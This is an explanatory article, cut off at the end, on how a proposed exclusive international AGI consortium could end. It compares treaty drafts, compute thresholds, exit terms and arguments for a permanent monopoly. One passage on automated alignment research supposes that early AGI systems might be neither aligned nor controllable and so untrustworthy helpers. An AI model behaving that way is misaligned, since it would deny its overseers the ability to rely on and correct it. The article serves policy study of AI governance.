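# How an exclusive international AGI consortium would end: sunset conditions and end states

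## What is an exclusive international AGI consortium, and what could it become?

An exclusive international AGI consortium is a proposed organisation that states would create by treaty and give the sole right to develop the most advanced artificial intelligence. Member states would support and govern it, and would forbid everyone else, including companies and governments, from doing the same work. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes one highly secure facility with a mandate to put safety before speed, and a worldwide moratorium on all other advanced AI development.

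No exclusive international AGI consortium exists as of December 2026, and no government appears to have proposed one. The closest official initiative is the "Manchester Compact", which Britain wants the G20 to sign in November 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four guardrails for the compact: human control, openness about risks, independent checks and protection from misuse. It does not propose a single AGI developer or a ban on others. The United States may reject even this compact, since President Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails, according to *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (Associated Press, 2026).

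### The terms

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI able to do essentially all the intellectual work that people do. Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge that the term has no agreed definition. They cite a narrower test, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and note that some people use AGI to mean superintelligence. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. The distinction matters because a consortium with a mandate to build AGI safely might succeed, and its members might then disagree over whether the mandate extends to superintelligence.

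Alignment is the task of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. Nobody knows how hard it is. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025), a study of a hypothetical US government project, calls it an open research problem and cites the AI company Anthropic's view that the difficulty could lie anywhere between very easy and impossible. Tests can reveal failures but cannot prove that no serious problem remains (Singh, *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*). Britain's AI Security Institute, the government body that evaluates frontier models, holds that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that no reliable proof exists that they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*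 (2026). Unsolved alignment is a main reason for wanting a monopoly, and therefore also a main reason one might last.

A trained model consists of numbers called weights, and anyone who copies the weights has the model. Some companies publish theirs. According to TVN24's *Europejskie partnerstwo AI. W planach "wielki model fizyczny"*, a report on the French company Mistral, anyone can download such an "open-weight" model and run it on their own hardware. For a consortium, being so easy to copy makes the weights a hazard, because a thief needs only a copy of the file and nobody can recall the copies. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a finding by the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, that without government help, companies may be unable to prevent theft by determined states.

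The line between permitted and forbidden work has to be something inspectors can measure, and proposals usually use a compute threshold. This is a limit on the computation used to train a model, counted in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. Hausenloy and colleagues suggested forbidding training runs above 10^24 FLOP. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need about 32 years to reach that figure, and ten thousand such chips at full speed would need a little over a day. The US executive order of 2023, which the government revoked in January 2025, set a threshold a hundred times higher, at 10^26 FLOP, and required companies only to report on models above it.

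Computation is only a proxy for ability, so a ban with a fixed computation threshold becomes less restrictive as methods improve, and members who want to maintain its effect must keep lowering the threshold. Suppose that better methods halve the computation needed for a given ability every year. A model as capable as one that takes 10^25 FLOP today could then be trained under a limit of 10^24 in a little over three years. Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge the problem and would lower the threshold over time. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, similarly argues that even a limit below current practice would not halt progress, since better training data and algorithms would continue to improve the models.

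### One developer and a ban on everyone else

Exclusivity means that the consortium has the sole right to do frontier development, backed by a ban on anyone else doing it. The right and the ban need quite different mechanisms.

The permitted developer is a laboratory. In the design by Hausenloy and colleagues, it would begin with models about as capable as existing ones and try to make provably safe versions. If that worked, it would expand their abilities slowly; otherwise, it would stop building and wait for new evidence.

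Signatory states would enforce the ban outside the laboratory through law and inspection. They would require cloud-computing companies, which rent most developers the machines they train on, to block training runs above the limit, and would verify one another's enforcement. Over the longer term, they would also have to track advanced chips and use export controls to deny them to states that stayed out or broke the rules. Narrow AI, built for particular tasks, would remain open to everyone. Hausenloy and colleagues also suggest national oversight and audits for training runs above a lower threshold, with a prohibition only above a higher one.

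Either part can exist without the other. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, holds a commanding position in its field because its machines cost so much, though no law forbids a rival collider. A prohibition can also exist without a permitted developer. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) called on governments to outlaw superintelligence, three years after co-writing the proposal for a body that would develop advanced AI on everyone's behalf.

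The case for combining the laboratory with the ban is that each makes up for a weakness in the other. Without a ban, a cautious laboratory is one more competitor, and Hausenloy and colleagues expect competition to favour unsafe systems, because safety measures reduce capability and commercial appeal. A ban alone offers states little in return for what they give up, whereas a consortium can promise them a share in medical and scientific results and, later, in the economic gains from more general systems. Hausenloy and colleagues admit, however, that many independent groups would probably make faster progress on safety than one central institution. As a partial remedy, they propose a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, with some loss of security and control.

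### Three things that can end

A promise that the consortium is "temporary" could refer to the ban on outsiders, the consortium's own development work, or the organisation itself. Each of these could end or continue, but development can't continue without an organisation, which leaves six possible combinations. In the table, "lifted" means the ban is either repealed outright or replaced by licences.

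| Ban on outsiders | Consortium's own development | Organisation | Resulting arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Running | Exists | Exclusivity, as at the start |
| In force | Stopped | Exists | A worldwide pause under the consortium's watch |
| Lifted | Running | Exists | An international developer among competitors |
| Lifted | Stopped | Exists | A regulator, or a body without a task |
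| In force | Stopped | Closed | A prohibition with no permitted developer |
| Lifted | Stopped | Closed | Development by states and companies, as before |

Hausenloy and colleagues prescribe the worldwide pause if the laboratory cannot prove its systems safe. The laboratory would stop building, and the moratorium would stay in place, so a company waiting outside the consortium would gain nothing. The prohibition with no permitted developer could arise if members lost faith in the laboratory but still feared a race.

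The ban also need not end all at once. Finke separates a relaxation condition, which raises the limit on computation by a step, from a termination condition, which ends an agreement permanently, and shows that the two differ only in degree, because a high enough limit amounts to no limit. Members may therefore have to lower the treaty's limit as algorithms improve, for as long as they want to preserve exclusivity, and raise it once they decide to open the field.

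### The end states

An end state is the arrangement that follows the initial period of exclusivity. Planners can aim at four of them.

Members might keep the consortium as a permanent operator that builds the most advanced systems and supplies them to members, somewhat as a public utility supplies power. Some in the industry favor a version of this. According to The News' *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals*, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman described a "Demis plan" to his staff in October 2026. Under the plan, named after Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, the leading laboratories would work through one international consortium that supplies models to participating nations. Governments would still have to ban AGI development outside the consortium to make it exclusive.

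Licensed competition would let several developers work at the frontier as long as they meet common safety requirements. Two recent texts describe a similar outcome, though neither would reach it through a monopoly. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes capability thresholds that a developer may pass only after demonstrating sufficient safeguards, with many companies still in the market. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario written as a recommendation, describes humanity delaying superintelligence until 2040 while dozens of companies catch up with the leaders.

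The consortium could instead stop building and become a regulator. The standard comparison is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. *Sam Altman advierte que la carrera por la IA podría terminar* (Infobae, 2026) reports that Altman prefers an overseer modelled on the IAEA, which would audit the most powerful systems before release and control the world's use of computing capacity. More than 30 political leaders have endorsed a call for an international agency, according to *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (PYMNTS, 2026). A regulator of this kind would probably coexist with licensed competition, since somebody has to issue the licences, and here the former monopolist would do it.

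Dissolution closes the organisation. Its weights, chips, staff and secrets must then move elsewhere, and the treaty's ban either lapses or passes to another body.

Nobody plans the other two endings. One is entrenchment, in which a temporary power survives after its purpose or mandate has gone. An entrenched consortium would be in the same row of the table as a permanent operator, so it is hard to spot from the legal form alone. The difference is that members choose a permanent operator openly, for reasons that still hold, while an entrenched consortium persists because those who run it or profit from it can block change. Finke warns that some actors may spend resources to keep restrictions in place even after development has become safe, and that a successful global project could grow powerful relative to any single signatory. Staff might also have reason to resist the consortium's closure.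 Hausenloy and colleagues would bind the scientists with non-compete clauses after they leave, so for many of them the consortium would be the only employer in their field.

Uncontrolled spread is the opposite failure. It could happen if someone steals the weights, a member resumes forbidden work secretly or openly (a breakout), or better algorithms make dangerous systems possible on ordinary hardware, even while the ban remains formally in force. Hausenloy and colleagues point out that safety research could also contribute to spread. The laboratory might learn to get the same ability from smaller opaque models, which would make its own work safer, but outsiders who applied the technique to the largest models could make them much more capable. They propose vetting research before sharing it, even with member states. Spread is harder to reverse than a consortium that stays open too long, at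 least as long as the members keep enough power to close it.

### Why the ending matters at the start

States would consider how they could leave a consortium before they joined it. Finke calls exit a vital consideration for the parties and reports that some people see the lack of consensus on it as a barrier to any agreement. A government's view of the risks and benefits of AI is likely to change faster than its views in other fields, and the government will want a plausible way out if that happens. Finke adds that violations are more likely if an agreement leaves too little room for exit, particularly if the other parties have no technical means of halting a defector's work.

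The parties would not all want the consortium to end in the same way. Finke assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. By joining, the United States would give up the use of that lead, and China would give up the chance to close it. Each would therefore want to know whether the end of exclusivity would restore their earlier ranking or start everyone from the consortium's level. A country with no frontier developers would join largely for the shared benefits, so it would worry that the consortium's closure might cut them off.

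The terms also affect behavior long before they take effect. If developers are confident that the restrictions will end on a fixed date, they can spend the preceding years preparing for a rapid build-up, and members may have to widen the restrictions to cover those preparations. Lobbyists can also concentrate their efforts on that date. Replacing the date with a condition changes these incentives but doesn't remove them, because companies with money at stake would work to satisfy the condition's wording whether or not the danger had passed.

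Writing about a purely American project, Hastings-Woodhouse argues that planning for what follows AGI should begin no later than the project itself, and ideally long before. The concern is that rival states would react with threats or sabotage as the project neared success. In an international consortium, some of those rivals would be members. When deciding whether to sign, they would still have their own laboratories and experts and could refuse to join. After years of exclusivity, the consortium would have much of the expertise and all of the strongest systems, so members would be negotiating its closure from a weaker position than they had when they created it.

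One argument against settling everything at the outset is that nobody yet knows what evidence of safety would be enough. Finke recommends that the parties set up an organisation at the start to work out the conditions during the agreement's first five years. Past treaties offer little help. Finke examined arms-control and environmental treaties, from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris Agreement, and found none with specific criteria for ending the whole treaty. They mainly address states that want to leave before the goal has been reached.

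## Do current proposals make the monopoly temporary?

Current proposals mostly leave open whether the monopoly would be temporary. The 2023 paper that proposed MAGIC has no end clause. A 2026 draft treaty for an international AGI project is labelled interim, but it only sets a deadline for agreeing on another arrangement. A 2025 draft for a general ban has unlimited duration and would create an international development project late in the process, as one condition for lifting the ban. Researchers and campaigners wrote all of these texts, and no government has negotiated over them. Gaps in the wording therefore reflect what the designers concentrated on and are little evidence of what states would accept.

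### A gate that only the laboratory can pass

In the MAGIC design, the laboratory's next steps depend on evidence of safety. Hausenloy and colleagues propose starting with narrow systems for scientific tasks, such as finding a cure for cancer. Research would move on to powerful general systems only if the laboratory's systems were deemed safe enough, but the paper does not say who would decide.

The moratorium on outsiders continues whether the laboratory fails this test and has to stop building, or passes and builds more capable models, which member states may deploy. The paper also provides for lowering the compute threshold but describes no circumstances in which members would raise it.

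The paper's abstract says that MAGIC can lay the groundwork for "long-term, safe regulation of advanced AI". This could mean that the monopoly is itself the long-term regulation, or that it prepares the way for something looser. Other passages don't settle which is meant. The paper describes its aim as "careful stewardship" rather than absolute prohibition, which suggests that the monopoly would eventually loosen. But the other institutions it mentions, such as an auditing body or a scientific observatory, would work alongside MAGIC rather than replace it.

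One of the precedents Hausenloy and colleagues cite, the Montreal Protocol, does suggest an ending. Under the protocol, states phased out chlorofluorocarbons, which were destroying the ozone layer, and industry moved to a safer substitute. If AI followed the same course, the laboratory would invent safe architectures, everyone would adopt them, and the ban would survive only for the opaque models they replaced. However, MAGIC's computation threshold applies whatever the architecture, which Hausenloy and colleagues regard as an advantage, so an outsider who trained a large model by the laboratory's own safe method would still be breaking the law. To follow the Montreal course, members would have to rewrite the ban around types of system, and inspectors would need a way to tell the types apart.

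In fairness, the paper is a short statement of a vision. It expressly leaves aside political feasibility and the legal rules for enforcing a ban, which would include an end clause.

### Twenty years as a minimum

A year later, Andrea Miotti, one of the three authors, followed up with a phased plan. Miotti founded and directs ControlAI, a non-profit working to reduce catastrophic risks from AI. In the Future of Life Institute podcast interview *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*, he described the plan as a way for humanity to survive superintelligence and flourish.

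*A Narrow Path* (2024) has three phases:

- **Phase 0, Safety.** Countries immediately adopt laws, policies and institutions that prevent anyone from developing AI that people cannot control.
- **Phase 1, Stability.** States build international institutions so that these measures don't collapse under geopolitical rivalry or rogue development.
- **Phase 2, Flourishing.** Researchers work out the scientific foundations for transformative AI under human control, including ways to measure intelligence and to engineer systems that are safe by design.

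The plan's summary gives a length of time only for Phase 0, whose measures should prevent superintelligence for the next 20 years. That figure is a minimum, since ControlAI's stated goal is a response that solves the problem for "at least 20 years". It does not imply that a working prohibition should end after that. The scenario *AI 2040* also gives a date but does not make it a legal deadline.

The world moves from one phase to the next when goals are met, not on set dates. Phase 2 assumes that states have prevented rogue development of superintelligence and have a stable international system in place. Both conditions are hard to observe, because outsiders can't tell a well-hidden project from no project, and calling a system stable partly means predicting its future.

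Phase 1 exists to preserve the restrictions of Phase 0, and the research in Phase 2 depends on the institutions of Phase 1. Reaching the last phase would therefore let people begin careful work towards transformative AI, but it would not by itself allow companies or individual governments to resume the development that Phase 0 had stopped.

### A deadline for a successor treaty

The philosopher William MacAskill has drafted a treaty that does address its own duration. The draft appears in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note published by the research organisation Forethought. He calls the note work in progress on a line of research he doesn't plan to pursue further, and expects many of the specifics to be wrong. The treaty would create an "Intelsat for AGI", modelled on the international satellite consortium.

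The preamble calls the treaty the basis of an interim arrangement. The parties must make "definitive arrangements" within five years of AGI's development or in 2045, whichever comes sooner. If the project achieved AGI in 2032, the deadline would fall in 2037. The 2045 date matters only if AGI has not arrived by the end of 2040. If AGI still did not exist in 2045, the parties would have to write permanent rules for a technology that nobody had built.

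The five years might start later than a reader would expect, because Forethought defines AGI as systems that can do essentially all economically useful tasks that people do, and do them more cheaply than the relevant experts. A system that could replace a whole research department but cost more than the department's salaries would not start the five-year period. If necessary, an expert committee would decide when the project had achieved AGI. The draft does not specify who would appoint the committee.

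Five years could also be a long time once the period had started. MacAskill wants the project to continue from AGI to superintelligence, and thinks this second step might follow very quickly. The organisation could then have superintelligence for several years before its members had to agree on what should become of it.

The clause ends only the arrangement's interim status, not the ban, the project or the organisation. Definitive arrangements could open the field to competitors, turn the developer into a regulator or make the monopoly permanent, and any of these would comply with the clause. The draft has no provision for the deadline passing without agreement, so members could dispute whether the limits on their own training still bound them. Amending the treaty is a major decision that needs two-thirds of the votes, so it is quite possible that members would fail to agree.

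Another draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), also relies on further talks. Its Article 6 commits states to negotiate in good faith over an international organisation that would enforce the treaty and update its thresholds. Such duties are useful because they bring governments back to negotiations, but governments can negotiate in good faith and still fail to agree, even with a deadline.

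Forethought's draft, of all these texts, has a good reason to be interim. MacAskill wants "at least a short-term monopoly", mainly to let the developer slow down during an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI rapidly speeds up its own improvement. He thinks being able to pause for even a few months at a time could be hugely valuable. He would also like to avoid locking in major decisions where possible, but he puts this last in a list ordered roughly by importance. A monopoly meant to allow a slowdown has a natural end point, when the explosion is over and the world has absorbed the results. MAGIC is meant to prevent unsafe development anywhere, so it has no such end point unless unsafe development becomes impossible or harmless.

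The draft also allows members to loosen exclusivity without a successor treaty. Its training limit is 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times the figure in the MAGIC paper. A member may exceed the limit with the organisation's approval if it accepts oversight to verify that the new model cannot meaningfully automate AI research. The organisation can change the limit as it learns more about AI capabilities and as algorithms improve. It can also hand its intellectual property to private companies or release a model's weights. Members could use these powers to end the monopoly in practice while the interim treaty was still in force. They could also sign definitive arrangements on time and leave the monopoly in place.

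MacAskill's proposal would also give the leaders of all the founding members access to kill switches in the project's data centres, as a precaution against the United States taking sole control. Founding members could use the switches to halt the consortium's own development, but the ban on everyone else would remain.

### A ban before a laboratory

MAGIC and Forethought's project would both start work under a monopoly and leave its ending for later. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) reverses this order. The paper comes from the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that has long warned of extinction from AI. Under its proposal, a coalition led by the United States and China would forbid training runs above 10^24 FLOP and research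 that advances towards superintelligence. It would also monitor training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP.

The draft does not create an international laboratory to do the forbidden work in the meantime. Scher and colleagues mention a joint global project as one alternative to their plan, but conclude that only a halt is acceptable. They believe nobody, including regulators and international bodies, knows how to align advanced AI. A joint project would reduce racing but would not solve this problem.

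The agreement should last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous. Scher and colleagues suggest that the conditions for lifting the restrictions may include:

- a strong field of alignment research that has spent years successfully solving alignment problems;
- an established consensus that the methods for aligning superintelligence work;
- strong controls on misuse and proliferation;
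- a globally monitored AI development project that proceeds with due caution.

World leaders might add requirements to solve or reduce particular problems, including unemployment, concentration of power and geopolitical instability. The proposal leaves the details open to debate.

The last item on the list, a monitored project, differs from the others because governments can found one whenever they choose, whereas alignment research may not succeed. If the project must exist before the restrictions end, it cannot train the systems it is meant to develop unless members first exempt it. Exempting it while keeping the ban for everyone else would create an exclusive consortium much like MAGIC. Scher and colleagues do not say whether the project would have a sole right to develop superintelligence, or how long that right would last. Their conditions would help members decide when to start a consortium,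 but not when to end it.

A tiered scheme could combine the two approaches. The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, proposed by the Canadian think tank Centre for International Governance Innovation, would permit very high-risk AI only in an international joint laboratory. AI posing an extreme risk to humanity would stay forbidden until developers could put sufficient safety measures in place. Exclusivity would then depend on how officials classified a system. As people learned to manage a kind of AI, officials could presumably move it from the laboratory to ordinary licensing, while newer systems took its place. The laboratory might therefore keep its monopoly indefinitely, even though each particular technology left it.

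### How long is "as long as necessary"?

Scher and colleagues think the halt could last decades. They write that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough, because experts disagree widely about how hard alignment is. Even if alignment turned out to be quick, they expect leaders to want years to deal with other problems, such as mass unemployment and misuse. They prefer to prepare for a long halt because leaders could later shorten it.

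An important objection is that a short pause might be enough if AI could do the alignment research. Scher and colleagues accept that this could work if developers had a detailed plan and were much more cautious than they are today, but they doubt it. Early AGI systems might be unable to solve the problem quickly, and more capable systems would be more dangerous. The early systems might also be neither aligned nor controllable, in which case people could not trust their help.

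The agreement would make this dispute hard to settle. It aims to stop progress before anyone creates AGI that could automate AI research, so nobody could test whether such systems make good alignment researchers. People who expect automation to work will see the halt as much longer than necessary, while those who share MIRI's fears will reply that the test is the danger they want to avoid. The five-year clock in Forethought's draft would also probably never start under this agreement, so only the 2045 date would matter.

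A halt lasting decades also needs more than a limit on computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, the number would fall about 3.5 billion-fold over twenty years, the period named in *A Narrow Path*. Progress can also come in jumps; according to the same research, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, provided about two years' worth of ordinary improvement on its own.

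This is why MIRI's draft restricts research into algorithms, a restriction its authors say they regret. They warn that if the research continued, ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and inspectors could not acceptably monitor those. A longer exclusive regime would therefore have to be more intrusive. A monopoly of a few years could perhaps rely on chip controls and an occasional cut in the threshold, while one of several decades would have to control what scientists may study.

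Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the halt may not last as long as necessary. Leaders who suspected a secret project might have to weigh the risk that it would succeed against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. The ban could then end because governments had lost confidence in it, even though none of the conditions for lifting it had been met.

### Unlimited duration and a guarded exit

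The legal text of MIRI's draft is stricter than the accompanying explanation. Article XV gives the agreement unlimited duration. The explanation suggests conditions for lifting the ban, but neither Article XV nor the article on revision refers to them. A government that believed the world had met every condition could cite no clause obliging the others to lift the ban.

Lifting the ban would require an amendment, which takes effect by consensus of the Executive Council, whose initial members are the United States and China. Other parties can recommend changes, but the Council may ignore them. A review conference every three years would be open to all parties, but it could not amend the agreement by itself. Scher and colleagues value the consensus rule as protection against short-term pressure to relax the limits. However, the rule would also let either founding country alone keep the ban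 in force after it had outlived its purpose.

The limits could be changed less formally than the agreement's articles. The Coalition Technical Body, the agreement's technical agency, may revise definitions and methods, including those relevant to training limits, subject to the Council's veto. It would also test permitted models to check whether the thresholds still made sense. In principle, it could open the field by raising the limits in steps, but this power is mainly meant for lowering them if tests show that small models have become more capable than expected.

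A treaty of unlimited duration can still end. Scher and colleagues point to the 1947 General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, which a 1994 treaty superseded when states founded the World Trade Organization. This is a model for negotiating a successor. They also mention the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which the United States left in 2019, citing Russian violations. That case shows how a treaty without an end date can fail once a major party withdraws.

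MIRI's draft makes withdrawal unattractive in order to prevent the second outcome. As under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state may leave if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, but it must give 12 months' notice instead of 90 days'. During those months it must help the other parties certify that it will be unable to develop dangerous AI. It must also destroy its advanced chip-making equipment and any cluster of AI chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025), or transfer them to Council-approved control.

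Even after withdrawal, a state would remain under the ban. If credible evidence showed that it was working towards superintelligence, the others could respond with sabotage, seizure of chips or, as a last resort, military strikes.

Scher and colleagues say that these terms go further than anything they readily found in earlier treaties, and admit that barriers to withdrawal are hard to make effective. North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and sanctions did not stop its weapons programme. Scher and colleagues list stronger options that parties could adopt, such as kill switches that would let the United States and China shut down each other's chips, or hardware locks that need continuing approval from several countries. Without such measures, the exit terms are least convincing for the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. If either decided to leave,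 the other parties would be relying on it to surrender computing power that it had just decided it needed.

The draft is vague about what would follow a successful halt. An appendix sketches six stages as a hypothetical path, not a recommendation. In the fifth, the world works on the problems that stand in the way of safe superintelligence. In the sixth, it applies the solutions and maintains "safety and coordination mechanisms", so at least some of the international mechanisms would outlast the ban.

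### The proposals side by side

The table sets out the terms that bear on an ending. For *A Narrow Path* it follows the plan's summary.

| Proposal | Duration | Trigger for change | Who decides | End state | Left blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC, by Hausenloy and colleagues | None stated | Proof of safety lets the laboratory build more capable models; nothing lifts the ban | Nobody named | "Long-term, safe regulation", with no details | Any route to ending the ban |
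| *A Narrow Path* | Phase 0 measures should hold for at least 20 years; no length for later phases | Prevention of rogue superintelligence and a stable international system | Nobody named | Transformative AI under human control | Who declares a phase complete, and whether the restrictions ever expire |
| "Intelsat for AGI", by Forethought | Interim, until five years after AGI or 2045 | AGI or the date, whichever deadline comes sooner | An expert committee on whether AGI exists, if needed; members on treaty amendments | "Definitive arrangements" of any kind | What happens to the ban if members can't agree |
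| MIRI agreement, by Scher and colleagues | Unlimited, with a review every three years | Suggested conditions on alignment, misuse, proliferation and a monitored project | The Executive Council, by consensus | Safe development of superintelligence, with some coordination bodies retained | How to measure the conditions, and whether the later project would be exclusive |

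## Should the monopoly ever end?

Even if the consortium finds a reliable way to align superintelligence, other developers would not have to use it. A developer in a hurry could skip it, and a terrorist group could use it to build an AI that faithfully helps with terrorism. If one such developer can cause a catastrophe, solving alignment does not make outside development safe, and the ban on it has no obvious end point.

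### One careless developer is enough

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a general version of this argument in his 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but the urn may also contain a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

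He hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point make devastation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop small groups from breaking the law, and no mechanism reliably settles disputes between states over vital security interests. People's motives also vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them.

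Bostrom finds greater caution by developers a weak remedy. A careful first developer might avoid an accident, but this helps little if "an onrush of incautious actors" soon gets the same technology.

Suppose, as an invented example, that 20 licensed developers each have a 1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in ten years is about 87%. Halving each developer's risk lowers the total only to 63%, whereas a single developer with the original 1% risk would have a ten-year total of just under 10%. Independence is a strong assumption, though, because developers who all used the consortium's method might all be safe or all fail together.

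The argument supports a permanent monopoly only if the world is permanently vulnerable, which Bostrom says is true only if no defence is possible. He says that a vulnerability closes once people have an affordable defence. It is not known whether such a defence against AI will be possible, and the answer may differ between dangers. Almost every developer wants its AI to obey, so a cheap, public alignment method might be enough to prevent most accidents, but it would not prevent deliberate misuse.

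Another argument against dismantling the consortium is that its members might be unable to rebuild it in time to meet a new danger. Bostrom points out that states can take decades to agree on a common response, but a new danger might give them only days. He suggests developing surveillance and interception powers in advance without using them fully. A consortium could do this by letting the ban lapse but keeping the inspectors and the register of chips. He accepts that even unused, such powers make oppression more likely.

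Bostrom claims only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too heavily on governance.

### Owning the uranium

American officials considered permanent international ownership of dangerous atomic technology in 1946, when the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report, advised the State Department on how to prevent an atomic arms race.

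*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposed an international Atomic Development Authority because its consultants doubted that inspectors could police atomic industries run by rival nations. The authority would carry out the dangerous activities itself and release small amounts of material for peaceful use. It would own or lease uranium and thorium wherever useful quantities existed, and would keep searching for new deposits. Any nation that mined its own uranium would be breaking the rules, so nobody would have to judge its intentions. This reasoning applies indefinitely, because the ore would not become less dangerous over time.

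The consultants wrote that the American monopoly would "inevitably disappear" in any case, and that international control would merely speed this up, since the United States would have to share its knowledge and some of its plants with the authority.

Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American proposal to the United Nations in June 1946, made it stricter. States that broke the rules would face punishment, and no great power could use its veto to escape it. The United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs banned and destroyed first. It also refused to surrender its veto or accept intrusive control by a body it expected the West to dominate. According to Wikipedia's *Acheson–Lilienthal Report*, the Soviets vetoed the Baruch Plan at the UN. They tested their own bomb in 1949 with help from spies, but Bostrom reports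 that they would have succeeded within another year or two without that help.

The Baruch Plan failed because neither side would move first and neither trusted the other with enforcement. States never tried permanent international ownership, so the episode is better evidence about how hard it is to start a consortium than about how long one should last. A leading AI power would face the same problem if it insisted on keeping its best models until everyone else had accepted inspection.

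The atomic monopoly would have had one advantage that an AI consortium lacks. A bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make, and better designs have not removed that need. Partly for this reason, only nine states had nuclear weapons when Bostrom wrote, and no terrorist group is believed to have had one. By contrast, the computation needed for a given AI ability keeps falling.

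### What permanence would cost

Bostrom (2026) argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that waiting is also dangerous. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure the diseases and ageing that kill most of them. He compares developing it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

His simplest model assumes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, if ageing no longer raises their risk of death. Launching it then increases life expectancy if the chance that it kills everyone, x, satisfies (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which holds for any risk below about 97%. This threshold depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure and would fall to 33% if superintelligence added only 20 years.

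A second model asks how long to wait while safety research reduces the risk. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate now (1/40), m₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), p₀ the risk of catastrophe if launched today, and r the continuous rate at which that risk falls. The best delay is

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)],

or zero if the result is negative. Take an initial risk of 50%. If research halves the risk every year, the best delay is 3.9 years. If research cuts it by 10% a year, the delay is 9.4 years, and people would then launch with a 19% risk of extinction still remaining. If research cuts it by only 1% a year, the model recommends launching at once, because waiting achieves so little.

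In a more detailed version, Bostrom assumes that safety research progresses fastest just after AGI exists, when researchers can study the real system, and slows within a year or two. The best pause once AGI exists usually lasts from months to a few years. This suggests that being able to go slowly is most valuable soon after AGI arrives, which favours a temporary monopoly over a permanent one.

But the model includes only the interests of people alive today. Bostrom notes that very long delays can be best if future generations count too and waiting lowers the risk of extinction. In his introductory note to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he warns that a full judgement would have to consider other important factors. Olle Haggstrom, a mathematical statistician, reads the paper as a case for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

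The model is also more relevant to delay than to monopoly. A permanent consortium could launch superintelligence and share the cures with everyone, and then the daily deaths would be no reason to allow competitors. The deaths would count against a consortium that stopped building or worked much more slowly than competing companies would.

An exclusive consortium might well make slower progress. In Forethought's note, MacAskill lists reduced innovation as a drawback of an international project compared with regulated private companies, and bureaucracy as a drawback compared with a purely American project. Without competitors, members would also find it hard to tell whether slow progress came from a difficult problem or a badly run laboratory.

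Concentrated power is a more serious drawback, because members may be unable to undo it. Bostrom warns in his 2019 paper that global governance could create a single point of failure. If a harmful ideology or special interest captured it, the rulers might never allow the experiments that would reveal a better system. A permanent consortium would add to that danger, because whoever captured it would also control the strongest AI.

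The monopoly would also lose legitimacy the longer it lasted. MacAskill's project would have nine founding members, all wealthy democracies, and the United States would hold 52% of the votes. He concedes that the founding group is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population, but thinks it may be the only feasible way to get meaningful international control. An emergency might excuse this arrangement for a few years, but making it permanent would be much harder to justify to the countries left out.

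In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes spreading ownership through the stock market. One or more companies would develop AGI under government rules, and investors from any country could buy shares, perhaps with a cap of 20% for each country. The host government would promise not to seize the business. Bostrom hopes that rival states with a stake in the profits would have less reason to race or commit sabotage. He also thinks that using established company law would be quicker, and perhaps more trustworthy, than creating a new international body.

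He concedes that people in poor countries would have very little influence, that the host government might still restrict exports of the best AI, and that China might continue with its own projects. The model is meant for the period before full superintelligence, and he takes no position on whether there should be one company or several. Since a government could license a single firm, the model is more an alternative to treaty ownership than an argument against exclusivity. It is relevant to how the consortium ends because members could keep a shared stake in AI after the ban was gone.

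### Systems that nobody should build

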